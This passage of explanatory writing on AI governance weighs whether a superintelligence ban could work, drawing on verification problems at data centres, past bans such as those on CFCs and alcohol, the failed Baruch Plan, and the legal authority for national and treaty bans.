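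Large training sites are easy to find, but inspectors may not be able to tell what happens inside. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI system might look much like one updating a search engine. It adds that most technologies do more harm as people build more of them, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. An AI ban may therefore need stricter compliance than earlier bans did. Factories broke the CFC ban for about six years, and scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover. Slavers shipped more than two million people across the Atlantic after Britain had banned its own trade, and historians still count that ban as a success. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics believe, a single breach could make a ban on it fail.

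Cooperation between rivals is the condition furthest from being met. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed because the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument that rivals will see a proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. A freeze on AI while American companies are ahead would do that, unless China received something in return. The same review finds that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, although most still fail.

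Legal authority is the smallest obstacle to a domestic ban. Congress and the British Parliament could both ban superintelligence, and careful drafting would answer most of the constitutional objections in the United States. But legal authority achieves little without the other conditions, as the alcohol ban showed. An international treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and its members would have a weak legal case for attacking a data centre in a country outside it.
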